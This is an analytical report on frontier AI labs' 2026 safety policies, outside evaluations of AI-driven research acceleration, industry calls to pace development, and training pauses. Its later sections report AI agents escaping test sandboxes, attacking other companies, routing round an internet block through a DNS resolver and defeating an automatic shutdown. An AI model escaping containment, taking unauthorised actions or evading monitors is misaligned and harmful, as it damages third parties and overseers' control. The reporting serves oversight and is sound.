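Anthropic loosened some of the details too. In 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic reasoned, perhaps correctly, that few employees could steal a model and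 that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of outside users.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) now lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

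| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it must do | Must it delay if it falls short? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' reduction of risk | Yes |
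| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A rival is close and has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing beyond its general plans | No |

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so even where the appendix doesn't require it.

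Critics answer that this removed the only part of the policy that could seriously constrain Anthropic. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls the 2023 pause commitment the one that "actually bound the company" and describes the rest as process. The table partly supports this criticism, because the situation in its last row is probably the most dangerous of the four and is the one in which Anthropic has no commitment to delay. Anthropic also has to judge its rivals' models and safeguards from outside, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

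Anthropic's argument is a good one against a pause that rivals would ignore, but a weaker one for the rewrite. Anthropic says that situation "has not yet arisen", and the previous text already had an exception for it. The rewrite changed the default. Anthropic previously had to hold back unless it was prepared to announce that a rival's recklessness justified going ahead. It may now go ahead unless it has good evidence about its rivals that obliges it to hold back.

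### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability.

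In the same revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This resembles the exception Anthropic had before 2026. The safeguards stay in place until OpenAI makes a public case for relaxing them, but OpenAI alone decides whether that case is good enough.

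Google DeepMind's commitment was looser from the start. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. By early 2026, all three companies had made at least some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did.

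### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The threshold for Anthropic's delay clauses concerns AI systems that speed up the development of better ones. If each model helps produce a stronger one sooner, every other dangerous capability could arrive faster than the company can prepare for it. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones.

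Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is faster: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
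- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to still faster acceleration.

"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which multiplies effective computing power by 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

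Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough to cross the threshold, because research also has to wait for training runs and many ideas fail. The February wording was ambiguous on this point, and Anthropic clarified it in April. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and the overall pace stayed constant. Both changes are reasonable, and each ruled out a reading under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

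### How fast METR thought Anthropic was moving

The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

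*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would have surprised them. Their main calculation used an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

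METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If the staff were even roughly right, most of that extra speed had not led to better models.

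METR's estimate is an imperfect match for the policy's definition. It is based on well-specified tasks rather than overall capabilities, and a model that can solve a problem with a checkable answer may still be poor at deciding which problem to work on. METR's baseline also includes months when AI may already have been helping. If it was, the estimate understates the speed-up relative to research without AI.

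Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public has to rely on METR's judgment of that evidence. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI development would be dangerous. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify.

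### The August risk report

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The staff survey behind the conclusion was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that the public version understated the acceleration, and calculates that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, or about two.

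METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The public report was therefore probably right about the threshold but misleading about how close Anthropic was to it, and only an evaluator with the private text could have noticed the problem.

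### What Anthropic did when it met the threshold

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, disclosed the change in its filings to the US securities regulator. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its work, not on what it had observed from current models.

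Apart from the filing, Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, so securities law may have done more than the safety policy to prompt the disclosure at that time.

The policy did not require a pause. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
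- test its models' goals and tendencies more systematically;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish its progress, subject to review by at least one independent expert.

The measures Anthropic plans to take itself could be valuable, but it can carry on training while it works on them. The industry-wide list is stricter. It would require a developer to make a strong argument that even well-resourced state hackers could not steal its models, and that nobody inside the company, including the chief executive, could misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not committed to meeting that standard on its own.

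The appendix on rivals could still have required a delay, but it is unclear whether it applied. It applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model or will "imminently" develop one. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic does not consider that model to have crossed the threshold, though it calls the judgment uncertain. Anthropic could therefore say without contradiction that it had met the threshold but did not yet have a highly capable model. Even if it had one, OpenAI and Google were so close that Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of a lasting lead, and it would also have needed strong evidence that their safety arguments were sound. Anthropic told investors it was "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 was still in force at the start of December.

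### Whether a promise the company can rewrite is worth anything

Sceptics argue that a pause costs a company most when its models are most valuable, which is when its executives have most reason to change the rule. Anthropic's record fits this prediction, since it replaced its pause promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, Anthropic is working to bring about the event that its policy treats as a warning sign.

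Defenders of such promises can accept all of this and still think them useful. When Anthropic dropped the pause, it had to publish the new text, explain the change and keep the old versions online, so anyone can compare them. A company may also build safeguards earlier to avoid the embarrassment of rewriting its rule, and Anthropic says its policy had this effect on its filters against weapons requests. The policy also gave METR a definite claim to test in August, because it included a published threshold against which a speed-up of 1.97 could be compared.

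The record has been useful, but Anthropic seems to have lost little by revising its policy. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company, but investors did not obviously mind. TechTrenches points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and has since raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's. Embarrassment may make a company finish a classifier on time, but it is unlikely to make one stop for months while its rivals continue. This is partly why the companies have turned to proposals for slowing down together. Laws that require a developer to follow its published framework help only until the developer amends the framework.

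A company could make its promise harder to escape by delaying any change that weakens it. Anthropic currently only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If every weakening change had to wait a year, the 2025 text would still have applied on 10 November 2026. That text required security against theft by state-level attackers for any model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic would have had to provide that security, hold the model back, or publicly invoke its exception for cases where rivals act recklessly.

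## The 2026 calls for a coordinated slowdown

A safety framework restrains at most the company that wrote it. Calls for all the leading companies to stop together predate the first of those frameworks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The leading companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced a new AI developer, xAI, four months after the letter.

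Dario Amodei still thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about safety research, but a six-month pause could also have given legislators more time.

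By 2026, heads of AI companies had taken up the idea. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei said there that he would prefer a slower timetable but that an enforceable agreement with rival countries would be very hard to reach. In an essay the same month, he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going, but eight months later he proposed slowing it.

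### Anthropic's conditional offer

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The call came at the end of *When AI builds itself*, which is mostly about how far Anthropic had automated its own work. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic admits this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People were still better than Claude at choosing which problems to work on, but if that gap closes too, AI systems could design their own successors.

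Anthropic wrote that it would "expect" to slow down or pause temporarily if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The word "expect" leaves it room to refuse, and the offer depends on verification systems that nobody has built, though Anthropic promised to help develop them. It thought a credible pause would need several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The labs would have to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

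Checking compliance may be the hardest part. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on could get ahead of everyone else. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, as a sign that verification is possible, but notes that such arrangements took decades to build. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

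Anthropic could have paused alone immediately, but it argued that this would mostly change which company was in the lead. It had given much the same reason in February for dropping its own promise to pause. In a June memo, OpenAI proposed a global body that could pause development. Such a body could make the decision instead of the companies, but only if governments gave it real power.

### What the staff asked for in July

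On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, employees of several frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety.

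The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the rate at which models improve, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, propose a speed limit, or name who should decide when to use the tools.

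The request was modest enough that people who disagreed with each other could sign it. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an "indefinite ban". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way AI experts disagree about extinction, the authorities would close the bridge immediately.

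By one tally in the same post, based on LinkedIn headcounts, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, including DeepMind. The statement is therefore better evidence of what many senior researchers think than of what most employees do. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, whereas Google's staff opposed their own management in the 2018 letter against Project Maven. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the new statement's wording.

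Some politicians wanted more than the signatories did. Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey backed the statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as the ones that had escaped from OpenAI, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. His plan has three steps, which the companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

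1. Each frontier developer gives continuing, employee-like access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

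Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support because of legal difficulties. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and suggested that spending even an extra year or two on making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the risk.

His rivals responded the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier joint calls, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz pointed out that the four still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

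### How the executives differ

They had endorsed different things. The table draws largely on statements that Huamani (2026) gathered in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*.

| Executive | Stopping | Slowing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Not proposed | Yes, within the US lead over China | Companies with government help, then governments; outside evaluators check |
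| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing "doesn't mean stopping" in his view, though OpenAI wants international ways to decide when to stop | Yes, at a significant cost | National rules, but companies can start without them |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Signed the 2023 letter | Yes, without details | Heads of labs meet, and rivals test each other's models |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Probably, if everyone joined | Yes, with details to settle | A standards body, probably funded by the industry |
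| Zuckerberg, Meta | No | Only as each company's own safety work requires | Each company |
| Huang, Nvidia | No | Only as each company sees fit | Companies and the market, with no new laws |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Not proposed | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | Many countries and fields, including academia |

Altman and Amodei, whose positions sound closest, disagreed about what to do if the government did nothing. Amodei wanted the government's help before rivals coordinated in certain ways, while Altman was ready to begin without it. Musk doubted that officials understood the technology well enough to judge a release, and thought a competitor given a week or two with a new model would have the skill and motive to find its faults. A competitor might also have a motive to exaggerate them. Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokerage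 firms fund and a federal regulator oversees. His body would therefore need legal backing to work the same way.

### Why each company races

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen to two developers, Fennick and Ostrow. Each must decide whether to slow down or race for a year. If they choose the same speed, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and earns $14 billion, while the other earns $4 billion.

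Racing also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both companies. The expected cost to each is $1 billion if both slow, $4 billion if one races and $7 billion if both race. Subtracting these costs gives the following results in billions of dollars, with Fennick's first.

| | Ostrow slows | Ostrow races |
|---|---|---|
| **Fennick slows** | 9, 9 | 0, 10 |
| **Fennick races** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

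If Ostrow slows, Fennick gets 9 by slowing and 10 by racing. If Ostrow races, Fennick gets 0 by slowing and 3 by racing. Fennick does better by racing in either case, and so does Ostrow, so both race and get 3, when both could have had 9 by slowing. This can happen even if neither is reckless. Exchanging sincere promises doesn't help much, since a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs.

Verification helps because each company can then make its own restraint depend on the other's. Suppose inspectors would expose a cheat after one month, and the other company would then start racing too. The cheat would earn at a rate of 10 a year for one month and 3 a year for the remaining eleven:

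(1/12 × 10) + (11/12 × 3) ≈ 3.6

That is far less than 9. With these numbers, a company gains by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than about ten months. If racing in secret were worth 20 a year, because the winner could expect to keep its lead, it would gain after a little over four months. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner when the gain from it is larger. Even perfect inspection does not guarantee a slowdown, because a company that expects its rival to race will still race.

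A fine of more than $1 billion removes a company's incentive to race while its rival slows. A fine of more than $3 billion makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $12 billion to have the same effect.

A binding rule with inspections and fines that large would raise each company's payoff from 3 to 9, and neither could escape it by rewriting its own policy. But if the rule covered only Fennick, Fennick would slow down while Ostrow raced, and Fennick's payoff would be 0.

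Zuckerberg in effect disputes the numbers. He says AI companies already face "significant liability" for harm, which would work like a fine. Liability may be enough for ordinary accidents, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns. The table also covers only the two companies. Other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, so they could reasonably want a slowdown even if both companies did better by racing.

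### How far a lead over China goes

China's developers are the obvious candidates for the part Ostrow plays in the last case. Amodei accepts that this restricts his plan. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he writes that democracies can pace themselves only within "the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If U.S. companies slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

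Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and Chinese developers keep up their present speed. If the Americans halve their speed, the Chinese catch up after sixteen months, having made sixteen months' worth of normal progress while the Americans made eight. The slowdown gives the Americans eight extra months for safety work, the same length as their original lead. In this example, Amodei's extra year or two would require a longer lead or an agreement with China.

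Amodei wants to pursue both. To protect the lead, he proposes stricter controls on chip exports, more action against smuggling and better security for the models, according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative critique of his plan. In a May paper, Anthropic argued that democracies hold a "substantial lead" in computing power. Amodei thinks any agreement with China would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic.

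The case against this is strong. Smugglers already get chips into China, Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and spies can steal models. The Patriot Post argues that the United States would have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. Nobody can measure the lead exactly, and a government that thought it had eight months when it had three would find out too late. President Trump said on the weekend of the essay that "whoever wins AI wins", and Zuckerberg had warned in August that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put US leadership at risk.

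One reply is that people rarely explain what winning the race means. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a slight advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. To the extent that Chinese developers advance by copying American models, slowing frontier development in the United States would slow them too.

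These replies weaken the claim that any delay is dangerous, but they do not show how to verify a pause in China. In September the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which are much weaker measures than inspections.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree

American companies also face a legal obstacle at home. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers usually benefit when companies compete to improve their products. If Fennick and Ostrow agreed to delay their next models, each could, like a member of a cartel, keep charging for its old ones without fear of losing customers to the other.

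Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after the essay, alleging such an agreement. They built the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, almost entirely from public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and a court order.

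Those statements show that the companies talked and that their leaders favour slowing down, but do not obviously show an agreement to slow by any particular amount. Companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately or lobby together for a law.

If there was an agreement, safety might be a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly built structures. The court rejected this, holding that a defendant cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is harmful. An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on how fast to improve them. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still called it an open question whether an agreement to slow new capabilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

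The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". A broad exemption would be hard to justify because it could protect talks about prices as well as talks about danger. A law that set the pace would largely avoid this problem, since the companies would be following a rule rather than agreeing among themselves.

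### Motives, timing and who sets the pace

Critics on the right suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants governments to require, and that his position threatens developers who release their models openly. A uniform slowdown would also tend to benefit the leading companies by preserving their lead.

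Robert O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, answers that he signed the July statement because he agreed with it, and that he believes the signatories he knows are sincere. They may well be, but sincere people can still write rules that protect their employers. A better safeguard would be to apply the rules only to the few developers with the most powerful models, so that the burden falls mainly on the companies asking for them.

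The timing has also attracted suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, days before its June report. A company that warns its product may soon be powerful enough to threaten the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision postponed a large source of money, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

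On the night the essay was published, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. This test is not quite fair because, as the payoff table shows, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still lose badly by slowing down alone. If the companies slowed down by agreement, they would invite the kind of lawsuit that was filed that week. But each company could follow some of its own recommendations without its rivals, such as admitting evaluators or holding back a model that its own tests showed to be unsafe.

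Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks Amodei believes what he writes but should not set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects most to the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines for refusing are severe. He predicts that an evaluator who sits among Anthropic's engineers for a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for a job there and end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron.

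METR's work at Anthropic supports both sides. It exposed the understatement in the August risk report, but Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier developers to have evaluators, so he and Karpf disagree mainly about how much a voluntary version is worth in the meantime. Until there is such a law, Anthropic can withdraw the access it has offered.

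## Slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out

Before Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some training because their models had broken into computers they were not supposed to reach. Both companies slowed down again in the autumn. Each time, they acted without an agreement binding their rivals.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July OpenAI was testing unreleased models in a sandbox closed off from the internet. Thousands of its AI agents escaped, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, a safety group OpenAI brought in afterwards, thought the agents had been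 trying to get a high score on their task and had no longer-term plan.

OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks starting in late July and moved resources to safety work. It also built monitoring tools that would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and stop the model automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

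On 20 September another agent got round the block on internet access by sending questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the review team received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The summer's repairs had apparently improved OpenAI's ability to detect escapes more than its ability to prevent them.

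This time OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use its models carried on as normal. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it. It would not restart the training run in which the escape happened.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had by then cut frontier training off from the internet. The condition for resuming was clear, but it concerned one security fault, and OpenAI itself decided when it had met the condition. Altman had set a much higher standard in an interview that Fortune published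 on 15 September, five days before the escape. He said OpenAI should not train or deploy models without a credible case that people can control and monitor them.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 may have cost the company more. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares in November, which gives some idea of how much money OpenAI put off raising.

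### Anthropic's pause and its delay

Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents behind the pause, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three escapes from test environments. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报.

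Anthropic slowed down again in the autumn, although no accident had forced it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next frontier model, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

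Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but "far from all", of the lost time.

The same essay introduced a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the new model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it may still use it for safety research and use its older models for anything. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step, and wants a law to impose a much longer wait on everyone.

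In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a six-week delay is substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have feared the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), although other news may have contributed.

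### How much slower development became

Customers would hardly have noticed the pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses, and five days later announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved a famous mathematics problem. GPT-6.2 followed in November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases suggest that the pauses were too short or too narrow to interrupt the supply of new products. They do not show that the pauses were fake, because a company can release a model it finished training before a pause.

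The six-week delay is also small beside the rough doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR estimated. If Anthropic made no progress at all for six weeks of a year and kept up the doubled pace for the other 46, its average speed would be

2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

times the earlier rate. The real effect is probably smaller, because research continues during the delay.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these slowdowns. The pre-training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s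 “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, stresses that such forecasts are very uncertain.

A two-week wait could matter more than a six-week delay, probably because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them in the next training run. The waiting period applies to every new frontier model, and each time researchers go without their best tool. These figures measure only lost time, however. If the staff Anthropic moved make the next model much safer, the delay could be more valuable than the figure of two or three days suggests.

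Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day waiting period. Even if six more generations of Claude separate the world from an AI that nobody can stop, six waits would add only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a narrower criticism. Amodei argues that Anthropic has most influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but concedes that it has some from behind. Mowshowitz takes this concession as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to race for the lead. It is also a reason to think the company could accept a longer delay.

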